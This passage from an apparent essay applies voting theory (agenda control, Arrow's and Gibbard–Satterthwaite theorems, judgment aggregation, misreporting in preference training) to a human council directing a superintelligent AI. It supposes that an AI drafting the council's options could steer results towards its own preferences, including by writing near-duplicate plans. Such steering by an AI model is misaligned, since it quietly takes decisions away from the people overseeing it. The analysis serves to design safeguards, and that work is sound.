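This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the paths that exist and assumes that somebody picks one. Geometry also makes outward paths slow. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the members' best points on either side. A single majority vote can move the result at most one circle diameter farther from the circle's centre. The circle is small when members' views balance fairly well, so an agenda-writer then needs many votes to get far. Votes to move towards the centre are much easier to win.

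Unlike Fiorina and Plott's groups, a standing council would decide repeatedly. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reports an experiment in which committees made a series of decisions with fixed preferences taken from the 1978 study. Their decisions moved away from the stable point as the experiment went on. As in earlier work, decisions were about as stable with a stable point as without one. The drift suggests that one-off experiments overstate how closely a group that keeps meeting will stick to a stable point.

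### When the AI writes the agenda

An ordinary computer with the members' rankings can find the best sequence of votes by working out which option would win under each one, even with ten options and 1,814,400 possible knockout sequences. But an agenda-writer usually lacks the rankings and has little idea who votes sincerely and who looks ahead. A superintelligence with records of the council's meetings could presumably estimate both, so a member who consulted it in private would gain a large advantage.

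If every member may consult the superintelligence, they can all learn where each vote leads. That would defeat a sequence of votes fixed in advance, like Ana's chain of four. It would not help much against a proposer who adapts, because the members in the secretary's case already reason perfectly and still end up with diluted medicine.

The AI could be that proposer. Like the agenda-setter Ali and colleagues describe, an AI that drafts the council's options would have no vote and would write each proposal after seeing the last result. If it had even a slight preference about the result, it could satisfy that preference while carrying out only orders that the council had properly adopted. If it had no such preference, the power would lie with whoever instructs it on drafting. Even an innocent instruction, such as to keep revising a plan until a majority accepts it, could take the council far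 from where it began.

An AI's speed makes this problem worse. A human chair seldom gets a committee to vote ten times on one question, which limits how far a chain of votes can go. An AI could draft a new package within seconds of each vote, and members might let it cast routine votes for them according to their known preferences, so the number of votes would no longer be much of a limit. This is inference from the theory, and it assumes that the council lets the AI choose which options to present. A council would be letting it do so if members voted only on options the AI had set out, like the three strategies towards China in *AI 2027*.

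### Remedies

A standing rule could fix the sequence before anyone knows the options, for example by ordering them by submission date. Members could still exploit the rule. Under sincere voting, the last option in the cycle wins, so Ana would submit medicine last. Drawing the sequence by lot after the list closes prevents this. In the cyclic council, each option wins a third of the time, whether or not the members look ahead. The council would in effect be choosing its command to the superintelligence by lottery, which it may find hard to accept if the command cannot be undone.

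If members rank all the options on a single ballot, nobody has to set an order of votes, but the majority cycle remains. The cyclic profile is symmetrical, so any rule that treats all members equally and all options equally must declare a three-way tie and leave the decision to the tie-breaking clause. With more members, ballots are seldom this balanced, but the choice of counting rule can still determine the winner, as it did with the 23 ballots in the first section.

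Giving every member the right to add options would stop the secretary's plan. When she proposed diluted medicine, any member could have added plain medicine, which would have beaten it 3–0. Similarly, Shepsle and Weingast conclude in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that a legislative committee that can block changes and make proposals still does not control its subject if other legislators can amend its proposals or force a vote on a bill it is holding back. But the list of options should close before the first vote. Otherwise, members could respond to each winner by adding the option that beats it, and the council would repeat the cycle.

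Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast also argued that real legislatures seem more stable than McKelvey's theorem would suggest because legislative rules forbid most of the comparisons that would produce a cycle. Shepsle pointed to the division into committees, each with its own jurisdiction, and to limits on the amendments that the full body may make. He called the result a structure-induced equilibrium, meaning a decision that is stable because of the rules as well as the members' preferences.

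A council can use the same device by voting on one question at a time. Suppose it must set the share of the AI's capacity that goes to defence and the share of the AI's actions that need human approval. Ana's best point is 10 per cent for defence and 50 for approval, Ben's is 60 and 20, and Chen's is 30 and 10. Separate votes give the middle value on each question, which is 30 for defence and 20 for approval. If members judge by distance from their best points, Ana and Ben would both prefer 35 for defence and 30 for approval. But neither change can pass alone, since Ana and Chen oppose more defence and Ben and Chen oppose more approval. Voting on the questions separately keeps the decision stable by preventing two of the three members from passing a combined change they both want.

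William Riker objected that members who disagree about results will soon disagree about the rules that produce them. The rule against packages offers no protection if Ana and Ben can change it by the same 2–1 vote. A council that relies on such rules should therefore require more votes to change them than to adopt an order, and not let the AI decide which matters count as one question.

Another structural remedy is to require two groups to agree. Bottom, Eavey and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* that a second legislative chamber makes a stable outcome more likely, including in cases where one chamber alone would have none. In a council of six split into two groups of three, every option can be beaten only if both groups cycle in the same direction. With three options and random rankings, the chance of that is 1 in 648, compared with 1 in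 18 for a single group of three. The drawback is that the council will more often have several unbeaten options and lack the majorities needed to change the current order.

Removing the agenda-writer's power does not protect a council from outside pressure. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) studies committees that choose a policy repeatedly and learn about each one by trying it. The agenda has no influence only if a Condorcet winner exists at every stage. Suppose one always does, and the council would choose medicine this year, but a company persuades it to try space instead. The trial can change only opinions of space, and medicine still beats every untried option, so next year the council will choose medicine or space. The company never ends up with fewer years of space than if it had not interfered. Where majorities can cycle, the trial might lead the council to some other option and leave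 the company worse off. The theorem does not measure how much influence a company could buy, but it means a council with a fair agenda still has to watch who is lobbying its members.

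## Turning votes into a consistent set of orders: Arrow's theorem

A single ranked ballot removes the need for an agenda, but the council still needs a rule for turning the ballots into instructions. A full ranking of the options would be most useful, because a very fast AI might have to drop one task and move to the next every few minutes. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can always produce such a ranking and also meet a few conditions that each look mild.

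### The five conditions

| Condition | What it means for the AI's instructions |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted preferences | The AI gets an answer whatever rankings the members submit |
| Consistency | The answer is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Unanimity | If every member prefers medicine to space, the AI ranks medicine above space |
| Independence | The AI's order of medicine and defence depends only on how each member orders those two |
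| No dictator | There is no member whose every strict preference the AI must share, whatever the others think |

The first condition is there because, as noted earlier, the council must adopt a rule before anyone knows the rankings. Allowing ties raises the number of possible rankings of three options from 6 to 13, so the rule for a three-member council must cover 13³ = 2,197 profiles instead of 216.

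Consistency matters because the AI may compare the options in any sequence. Suppose it divides a hundred options among copies of itself, each copy picks the best of its batch, and the copies then compare their winners. If the options are ranked, the result is the same however the AI draws the batches, but if there is a cycle, the result depends on the batches, just as a council's decision can depend on the agenda.

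Independence, formally called independence of irrelevant alternatives, prevents the AI's ranking of medicine and defence from reversing just because council members change their minds about space. People have argued about this condition more than about the other four.

With two options, majority voting meets all five conditions if there is an odd number of members and nobody is indifferent. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats members equally, treats options equally and always responds to a changed vote in the right direction. With three or more options, majority voting can fail to meet the five conditions.

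### Why the conditions conflict

Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, shows how to identify the dictator in any rule that meets the first four conditions. His first proof, applied to Ana, Ben and Chen, has four steps.

1. Suppose every member ranks space either first or last, though they may disagree about which. The AI must then rank space alone at the top or alone at the bottom. If it did not, some option would be level with space or above it, and another would be level with space or below it. Call them medicine and defence. Now let every member who does not already prefer defence to medicine move defence above medicine. Space stays at the end of each ballot, so nobody's comparison of space with the other two changes. By independence, the AI still ranks medicine at least level with space and space at least level with defence, which puts medicine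 at least level with defence. But all three members now prefer defence to medicine, so by unanimity the AI must rank defence higher, which is a contradiction.

2. Start with three ballots that rank space last. By unanimity, the AI ranks it last too. Ana, then Ben, then Chen moves space to the top of the ballot, and once all three have done so the AI must rank it first. Every ballot has space at one end throughout, so by step 1 the AI's ranking of space can only jump from bottom to top. One member's move causes the jump. Say it is Ben's.

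3. Now let Ben rank medicine first, space second and defence third. Ana ranks space first, Chen ranks it last, and both order medicine and defence however they like. On medicine against space, the three ballots are the same as just before Ben's move in step 2, when space was at the bottom, so the AI ranks medicine above space. On space against defence, they are the same as just after his move, when space was at the top, so the AI ranks space above defence. It must therefore rank medicine above defence, whatever Ana and Chen think. By independence, this holds whenever Ben prefers medicine to defence. With the two names swapped, the argument shows that he can also put defence above medicine.

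4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with defence in the role of space. They identify a member who decides between medicine and space. But in step 2, Ben's move reversed the AI's order of medicine and space while the other ballots stayed the same, so that member must be Ben. Putting medicine in the role of space shows that he also decides between space and defence. Ben is a dictator.

The argument works for any number of members and any number of options above two. Ben stands for whichever member the particular rule favours.

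Choosing a single winner instead of a ranking does not avoid the problem. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem holds for rules that return only one winner or a set of acceptable options. The council must still give up at least one condition or let members report more than a ranking.

### Giving up independence

The Borda count violates independence but satisfies the other four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) has an example that fits the council. Ana ranks medicine first, then defence, space and idle. Ben and Chen rank defence first, then medicine, space and idle. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, defence gets 8 points and medicine 7. Then Ana comes to dislike defence so much that she moves it to the bottom. Defence drops to 6 points and the AI switches to medicine, although no member's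 preference between the two has changed. Ana could get the same result by moving defence to the bottom without having changed her mind.

The Borda count still satisfies a weaker form of independence. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, explains that the winner cannot switch from one option to another unless some member changes the order of the two or the number of options ranked between them.

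That still lets the list of options affect the result. If Ana and Ben prefer medicine to defence and Chen prefers defence, medicine wins 2–1. Suppose the AI adds two trivially different versions of the defence plan, and every member ranks them directly below the original. Medicine now gets 6 points and the original defence plan gets 7, so defence wins. Conitzer and colleagues say that the Borda count handles near-duplicates badly, and that these are common when the options are AI-written responses. An AI that drafts the council's options could therefore decide a question by how many versions of each plan it writes, perhaps without intending to.

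A council could adopt something like the Borda count without knowing it. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. According to the Stanford chapter, one common training method, direct preference optimisation, favours responses in line with their Borda scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) also describes such training as implicit voting, most notably by Borda count. The match is exact only under certain assumptions about how developers sample the pairs and model the choices. A council that trained its AI on its members' comparisons might therefore have a voting rule that nobody had chosen or could easily describe.

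Other rules give up independence but rely on head-to-head majorities. Copeland's method ranks each option by its wins minus its losses. In the first profile of Ana, Ben and Chen, space beat both rivals and medicine beat defence, so Copeland's ranking is space, medicine, defence. When Ana swapped her second and third choices, the majorities formed a cycle and all three options tied. The ranking given to the AI therefore changed from medicine above defence to a tie between them, although nobody had changed their order of those two options.

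In the first section's 23-ballot example, ranked pairs dropped the narrowest majority and ranked B above A, although 12 voters preferred A. The order of A and B depended on voters' opinions of C. Like Copeland's method and unlike the Borda count, ranked pairs always puts a Condorcet winner first. Nicolaus Tideman designed it to resist distortion by near-duplicate options. But it cannot settle a cycle in a three-member council, because every majority is the same size, 2–1.

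Conitzer and colleagues conclude that rules based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Several critics of Arrow think little is lost by doing so. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes change, the new collective ranking need not bear any particular relation to the old one. Gerry Mackie argued that the word "irrelevant" has two senses in Arrow's condition. In the 2000 American presidential election, it was reasonable to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln when comparing Al Gore with George W. Bush. But the condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

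Mackie's point applies well to a council, because Ana's colleagues can infer something about how much she dislikes defence from her ranking it below idle. Little's point is less persuasive when the AI is already at work, because a change of mind about space could make the AI abandon medicine for defence halfway through. The political scientist Iain McLean defended independence for a different reason, arguing that voting rules become grossly manipulable without it.

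### Giving up one of the other conditions

When preferences are single-peaked and the number of members is odd, majority voting meets every condition except the first. With an even number, ties can prevent the votes from producing a consistent ranking. Suppose a council of two is choosing whether defence should get 10, 30 or 60 per cent of capacity. Ana ranks these 10, 30, 60 and Ben ranks them 30, 60, 10. Their votes tie between 10 and 60 and between 10 and 30, but both prefer 30 to 60. If ties meant equality, 30 and 60 would both equal 10 and so equal each other, which contradicts that shared preference, so the result is not a ranking.

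Hervé Moulin's 1980 idea of a phantom voter solves this. The council agrees in advance to add one fixed ballot that nobody casts and that is single-peaked along the same line. If the phantom ranks the shares 10, 30, 60, that becomes the council's ranking. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, which had ten members and no rule for a 5–5 tie, could have used a phantom that always favoured the more cautious option.

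A council cannot be sure that its members' preferences will stay single-peaked. Some political theorists hope that discussion will make them so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues with evidence that it sometimes helps. The voting rule still needs a clause for cases where preferences are not single-peaked.

The economist James Buchanan attacked the consistency condition in 1954 because he thought Arrow had wrongly expected a group to have rational preferences like a person's. Arrow replied that a consistent ranking makes the final choice independent of the path to it. That is a good reason to want one when a machine will apply it thousands of times. Path independence doesn't need the full condition, though. It is enough that strict preferences are consistent, so if medicine ranks above defence and defence ranks above space, medicine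 must rank above space. Ties need not carry over in the same way.

Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that this concession leads only to oligarchies. A fixed group of members gets its way whenever all of them strictly agree, and each of them can block any strict preference that goes against their own. Suppose Ana and Ben are the oligarchs. Ana ranks space first, then medicine, then defence. Ben ranks medicine first, then defence, then space. The AI must rank medicine above defence, because both of them do. It must treat space as tied with each of the other two, because Ana and Ben disagree about it. Chen cannot override either of them. The AI is left with two unbeaten options, medicine and space, and no instruction about which to choose.

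If every member is an oligarch, everybody has a veto, with the risk of deadlock described earlier.

Arrow thought that no one would dispute unanimity except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". A council that commands a superintelligence might have a better reason to reject it. For example, it might require the AI to refuse to build certain weapons even when every member asks for them. But such limits do not help the council decide other questions. Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that if a rule drops unanimity but fixes no ranking of two options in advance, it must treat all options as equal, follow one member's ranking, or reverse one member's ranking.

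Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that unanimity can also conflict with letting members control their own affairs. Suppose the AI can act as a personal adviser to Ana, to Ben or to neither. Ana would most like nobody to have the adviser, but would rather have it herself than let Ben have it. Ben thinks Ana needs it most, so he would most like her to have it, but he would rather have it himself than see nobody use it. If each decides about their own use, Ana's choice puts "neither" above "Ana", and Ben's puts "Ben" above "neither". Both prefer "Ana" to "Ben", so unanimity puts "Ana" above "Ben" and completes a cycle. The members of a council with equal access to its AI could easily have such preferences, since each will care what the others do with it.

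### Scores instead of rankings

Arrow's theorem assumes that members report only rankings. If they give each option a score, a rule can order the options by their middle scores. In the example below, the members' rankings form the familiar cycle, but the AI gets a consistent ranking of medicine, defence, space:

| Member | Medicine | Defence | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 |
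| Chen | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Middle score | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The rule works for any scores, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It also meets a version of independence, because the order of medicine and defence depends only on the scores for those two. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki built a more refined voting method on this idea. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that grading options "changes the nature of voting".

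The members' scores may not mean the same thing. If Ben gave space an 8 instead of a 4, his ranking would be the same, but space's middle score would become 8, moving it from last place to first. The other members cannot tell whether he likes space more or merely scores generously. Balinski and Laraki require voters to have a common language of grades. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people may differ widely in what they require for each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility result much like Arrow's applies again.

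If the council required every member to give 10 to their favourite option and 0 to their least favourite, as all three do in the table, a member's score for medicine would depend on what else was on the list. Irrelevant options could then affect the result again. Sen proved that an impossibility remains even with precise measurements of how strongly each member feels, unless those measurements can be compared between people. The AI would have to be able to tell, for example, whether Ana's wish for medicine is stronger than Chen's wish for space. Arrow doubted that such comparisons made sense.

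### How much the theorem rules out

Riker also took Arrow's theorem as evidence that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That is a strong conclusion to draw from it, because a single profile can make a rule fail one of Arrow's conditions, and the theorem doesn't show how often such profiles occur. Majority voting among three members, for instance, fails in only 12 of the 216 profiles counted earlier.

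An and Du think universal guarantees can be too pessimistic, because they exclude rules that would work well on realistic preferences. They can also be too optimistic, because a rule may fail badly when conditions change or people adapt to it. Bachmann and colleagues, who do not rely on Arrow's theorem, suggest treating conditions such as unanimity as quantities to measure. One of their tests compares an AI system's output with what it would have produced if it had ignored everyone's wishes. The system fails if everyone consulted prefers the second output. A council could run a similar test on its past decisions and count the failures. But a low count from ordinary meetings would be weak evidence about the first meeting at which members had something very large to fight over.

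A dictator in Arrow's sense also need not have any power. Suppose Chen always copies the ranking of whoever sits beside him. Two of the three ballots then always match, so majority voting never cycles and Chen is always on the winning side. He fits the definition of a dictator although he only follows others. Arrow's first condition excludes this case because it requires the rule to handle every profile, including those in which Chen disagrees with both colleagues.

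### Written policies that contradict themselves

A council may prefer to give the AI findings and principles from which it can work out what to do. Suppose the policy is to build a new kind of reactor if, and only if, the design is safe and the region needs the power. The members judge as follows:

| Member | Is the design safe? | Does the region need power? | Should the AI build? |
|---|---|---|---|
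| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chen | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the policy. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) proved that it is not limited to majority voting. If the questions include two separate propositions and their combination, no procedure can accept every consistent set of judgments, count members equally, decide every proposition by the same method, and always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

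The AI builds the reactor if the council votes on the two premises and lets the AI draw the conclusion, but not if the council votes only on the conclusion. Voting on premises gives the AI reasons that it can apply to the next case. If the council has found the design safe, the AI can use it in another region without asking again. The AI cannot tell from a bare "no" whether the council objected to the design or to the region.

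However, voting on premises can impose something that nobody wants. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes 2–1, so a vote on the premises would take away their pay rise. A council that voted separately on three conditions for the reactor could likewise order the AI to build it when every member was opposed.

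Members who can guess one another's views will argue for the method that suits them. Ana wants the reactor, so she should propose voting on the premises. If the council agrees, Ben can defeat her by voting that the design is unsafe, although he believes it is safe. The council then rejects the reactor, as he wishes, but the AI has a false finding on record and may reject the same design in a region that badly needs it. Whoever writes the questions can also influence the result. If everyone votes honestly, "safe and needed" fails 2–1 as a single question, but "safe" and "needed" both pass as separate questions.

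A council could fix the method in advance and set a stricter test for orders it cannot undo. For example, the AI might build only if a majority accepted each premise and a majority also backed building in a separate vote. Ben would then have no need to lie about safety, because he and Chen could vote against building. The drawback is that the council would sometimes accept the reasons for an action but refuse to act, and would then have to explain to the AI how to treat those reasons in future.

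List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, found that the contradiction cannot arise if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. Ana, Ben and Chen cannot line up this way on the reactor. Chen must stand at one end because of the question about safety, and Ben at the other because of the question about power. That leaves Ana, the only one who wants to build, between two members who don't.

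Contradictions can also build up over months, even if the council never votes on linked questions at the same meeting. Suppose that in January a majority caps the AI's total capacity at 100 units, all of them already in use. In June a different majority gives medicine another 20, and in September the council votes against cutting anything else. Ana may have supported the cap, the increase and the cuts needed to make room for it, while Ben supported only the cap and Chen only the increase. The AI would then hold three properly adopted orders that it could not carry out together. If the newest order prevails, today's majority can repeal old safeguards without mentioning them. If the oldest prevails, an order the council has just adopted may have no effect.

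## Checking whether a member gains by misreporting

In the reactor vote, Ben could block the project by reporting that a safe design was unsafe. Ranked ballots give members similar opportunities. Anyone judging an order rule has to check whether a member could ever get a better result by submitting a false ballot, which is possible under almost every rule.

### A false ballot in a Borda count

Suppose the council uses a Borda count on four options, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. Ana and Chen rank medicine first, then defence, space and idle. Ben ranks defence first, then medicine, space and idle.

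| Ballots | Medicine | Defence | Space | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote sincerely | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben reports defence, space, idle, medicine | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana responds with medicine, space, idle, defence | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Ana and Chen both respond that way | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Ben prefers medicine to space and idle, but he ranks it last because it loses a point for each place it drops, and losing two points puts defence ahead, 7–6. Either Ana or Chen could undo this by ranking defence last. If both do, medicine ties at 6 with space, which is third in everyone's true ranking, and the tie-breaking clause may put the AI to work on space. Ana and Chen each have good reason to retaliate, and neither knows whether the other will.

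The false ballots also leave the AI with a misleading ranking. In the last row, defence ranks below space and ties with idle, although all three members prefer defence to both. If the AI then found medicine impossible and moved down the list, it would start on space.

A rule is manipulable if some member, in some profile, gains by misreporting, and strategy-proof otherwise. For a small council, this is easy to check by trying every false ballot in every profile. With three members and three options, there are 216 profiles and each member has five false ballots in each, which makes 3,240 cases. Four options make 953,856 cases, which a computer can still check quickly. The Borda count is manipulable even with three options. When critics pointed this out to Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the method to the French Academy of Science in 1770, he replied that it was "only intended for honest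 men", as Dowding and van Hees (2006) recount in *In Praise of Manipulation*.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Robin Farquharson and the philosopher Michael Dummett conjectured in 1961 that no reasonable rule would pass this check. Gibbard (1973) proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. The theorem covers any rule that meets four conditions:

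- There are at least three options.
- Each member submits a ranking without ties, and the rule accepts every combination of rankings.
- The rule always returns exactly one option, and chance plays no part.
- Every option wins in at least one profile.

If such a rule is strategy-proof, it has a dictator, meaning a member whose top choice wins in every profile. Equivalently, as Conitzer and Walsh write in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, with three or more options a rule of this kind must have a dictator, exclude some option completely, or be manipulable.

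Excluding an option helps only if no more than two can still win. A council that excludes idle but keeps medicine, defence and space still has the same problem. With two possible results and an odd number of members, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a false vote can only help the option the member likes less.

Rules that never cycle can still be manipulated. Suppose the AI stays idle unless all three members name the same option. Ben and Chen name defence. Ana prefers medicine, then defence, then idle. If she names medicine, the AI stays idle, so she does better by naming defence.

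The theorem follows from Arrow's. Gibbard and Satterthwaite both used the voting rule to construct a ranking, then showed that the ranking would have to meet Arrow's conditions. The proof below does the same, starting with a step from Endriss's *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (2023). It assumes a strategy-proof rule that meets the four conditions.

1. Suppose medicine wins, and some members then change their ballots without moving any option from below medicine to above it. Medicine must still win. If it does not, change the ballots one at a time until the winner changes. Say this happens at Ana's ballot, and defence becomes the winner. If her new ballot ranks medicine above defence, then a member whose true ranking matched the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one. If her new ballot ranks defence above medicine, then so did the old one, and a member whose true ranking matched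 the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one. Either way, the rule is manipulable.

2. If every member prefers medicine to defence, defence cannot win. Medicine wins in some profile, and by step 1 it still wins if every member moves it to the top and then rearranges the rest. An option that everyone ranks first therefore always wins. Now suppose defence won although everyone preferred medicine. If every member moved medicine to the top, nothing would overtake defence, so defence would still win. But everyone would now rank medicine first, so medicine would have to win.

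3. Compare any two options by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each member's order of the two, and seeing which wins. By step 2, one of them must. By step 1, the order of the options below them makes no difference. The comparison therefore depends only on how each member orders the two, which is Arrow's independence condition. Step 2 also supplies his unanimity condition.

4. These comparisons cannot cycle. Put medicine, defence and space at the top of every ballot. One of them wins, say medicine. Moving space down to third on every ballot takes nothing past medicine, so medicine beats defence in their own comparison. In the same way, it beats space. Any three options therefore include one that beats the other two, which leaves no room for a cycle.

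5. The comparisons now form a ranking that meets Arrow's conditions, so they always follow one member's preferences, say Ben's. Suppose Ben ranks medicine first but defence wins. Move medicine and defence to the top of every ballot, in each member's existing order. Nothing overtakes defence, so it still wins, which means that defence beats medicine in their comparison. But the comparison follows Ben, who prefers medicine. Ben's top choice must therefore always win.

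The theorem guarantees an opportunity in at least one profile. How often opportunities arise, and how easily members can find them, are separate questions.

### Ballots that are not rankings

Gibbard's main result rules out most ways of avoiding the theorem by collecting something other than rankings. It covers any procedure in which each member makes a move, such as marking a ballot, writing a letter or answering questions, and the moves together determine the outcome. If chance plays no part and at least three outcomes are possible, then either the procedure has a dictator or some member could have preferences for which no move is best whatever the others do. The result also applies to private conversations with the AI, provided that the same conversations always lead to the same order.

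Arrow's theorem does not apply to the middle-score rule from the previous section, but Gibbard's does. If Ben raises his score for space from 4 to 8, space overtakes medicine, as that section showed. He prefers space to medicine, so he gains by exaggerating.

Members can also gain by leaving out options they would accept. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, describe three friends who each list the holidays they would accept. A system then picks the plans that differ from the three lists in the fewest details. Marie would accept a short trip to the mountains, a short break at home, or a long holiday that includes both mountains and seaside. Alain would accept a long holiday by the sea or a short one in the mountains, and Pierre a long holiday by the sea or a short break at home. Three plans tie: the short trip to the mountains, the short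 break at home, and the long holiday by the sea alone, which is not on Marie's list. If she leaves the long holiday off her list, the system returns only the two short plans, both of which she would accept.

A council that asked its AI to find compromises would give every member a reason to seem inflexible. Everaere and colleagues consider misreporting a more serious problem among sophisticated artificial agents than among people, because the agents compute better.

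### Rules that return ties

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only voting rules that always pick a single winner, but many rules sometimes return a tie. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, extended it to rules that return a set of winners. Ties make it harder to tell whether a member gains by misreporting. If she ranks space between medicine and defence, you cannot tell from her ranking whether she would prefer space for certain or a three-way tie. That depends on how she expects the tie to be broken and how strongly she feels about each option.

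The usual version of the theorem, which Endriss gives, considers optimists, who judge a set of winners by the option in it that they like most, and pessimists, who judge it by the one they like least. Suppose there are at least three options, the rule accepts every combination of rankings, and each option is the only winner for some combination. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by misreporting, the rule has a weak dictator, a member whose top choice is always among the winners.

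One rule returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise a tie between all three options. In the council's first profile, space is the Condorcet winner, and Ana ranks medicine first, space second and defence third. If she swaps space and defence on her ballot, the majorities form a cycle and all three options tie. If she is optimistic, she prefers the tie because medicine might win. If the cyclic ballots are instead sincere, Ana's true ranking is medicine, defence, space. If she is pessimistic, she fears that space will win the tie. She can prevent this by ranking defence first, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

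Duggan and Schwartz's own version concludes that one member is a full dictator, whose top choice is always the only winner. It requires only that each option can be among the winners, but it forbids ties when all the ballots are identical and when they differ only because one member has swapped the top two options. They count a false ballot as manipulation if, whatever the member believes about how ties are broken, some strength of preference consistent with her ranking would make it worthwhile. This is equivalent to testing optimists and pessimists. They also found that the Condorcet rule above passes for three members and three options under a much stricter definition of manipulation, so the result depends partly on what counts as a gain.

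No optimist or pessimist can manipulate the rule that returns each member's favourite, and under this rule every member is a weak dictator. But if Ana, Ben and Chen have different favourites, the AI receives three options and no decision, so the council needs a further step to choose among them. Conitzer and Walsh point out that if this step is a fixed procedure, the whole process again returns a single option, and the original theorem applies.

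Letting the AI break ties would not remove the problem either. When the presidential election of 1824 produced no winner, the U.S. House of Representatives had to settle it, and Duggan and Schwartz note that the outcome surprised some voters more than others. Only members who could predict the AI's choice would know when a tie was worth creating.

### A Borda count hidden in training

Training on people's choices can resemble a Borda count, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* when the match is exact. In the method they study, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a score to each response so that a larger gap in scores means a greater chance that people choose the higher-scoring one. The developer pools the answers, so the scores don't reflect who gave which answer.

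The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up, that there are unlimited answers, and that the model can give any option any score. Under these assumptions, the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda count. Fitting brings each option's predicted wins as close as possible to its actual wins, apart from the effect of a small penalty on extreme scores, so options that win more comparisons get higher scores.

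If Ana, Ben and Chen each compare every pair of the four options once, each option takes part in nine comparisons. With sincere answers, medicine wins 8 of them, defence 7, space 3 and idle none, which are the Borda totals. Ben can put defence ahead by answering two of his six questions falsely, saying he prefers both space and idle to medicine.

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that people whose answers train a model have an incentive to misreport. Council members would have the same incentive whenever they jointly trained or corrected their AI. In real training, Ben could not predict the effect of a false rating as precisely as in the example, because the data are limited and a large model generalises from each answer to other cases.

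The same paper proposes a model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. It tests this on a public dataset in which some people judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the model, the responses themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when it was trained only on the helpfulness judgments, 77 per cent when it was trained only on the harmlessness judgments, and 53 per cent when it was trained on both. A council could use such a model to find where its members' ratings conflict, but it would not show which ratings were false.

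One dishonest member could do a lot of damage. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that a method designed to learn from several people with different wishes can produce an almost arbitrarily bad model in the worst case, even if only one person misreports. In their example, a person who disagrees with everyone else pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody values.

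Making the training strategy-proof can also lower the average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method in the worst case achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of people. That is a third for a council of three and a fifteenth for a council of fifteen.

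An automated search for profitable false reports may miss some, and An and Du warn that a learned rule can look safe in training and then fail against a stronger search. A superintelligence advising one member would probably search better than whatever the council used to test its rule.

### Whether misreporting does harm

Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry about strategic voting. Voters may abandon an option that most of them like because each expects the others to abandon it. Nobody then learns how popular it was, which also makes the next decision worse. Voters who know less about the others cast less effective votes, and everyone spends effort on tactics instead of something useful.

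The loss of information matters more when an AI uses the ballots to interpret vague orders. If Ben ranks medicine below idle to help defence, the AI may conclude that he objects to medical work and give medicine less of his project's spare capacity. The council could tell the AI to treat ballots only as votes, not as evidence of what members want. But the AI would then have to learn what they want some other way, and members could misreport there too.

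Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees think democrats should not worry about manipulation. Their first argument is that much of it is sincere. In the 2000 American presidential election, some people who liked Ralph Nader best voted for Al Gore because Nader had no realistic chance. Given the choices they really had, they wanted Gore to win. Dowding and van Hees compare this to buying beer because you cannot afford champagne.

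A manipulation is insincere if members support one option in order to get another, or gain only by misplacing options lower on their ballots. A voting rule leaves no one dependent on insincere manipulation exactly when the winner would still win if some members changed their ballots to put it first, however they ranked the rest. Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, passes this test, but the Borda count does not. Under the Borda count, Ben already ranks defence first, so he can help it only by misreporting how he ranks the others.

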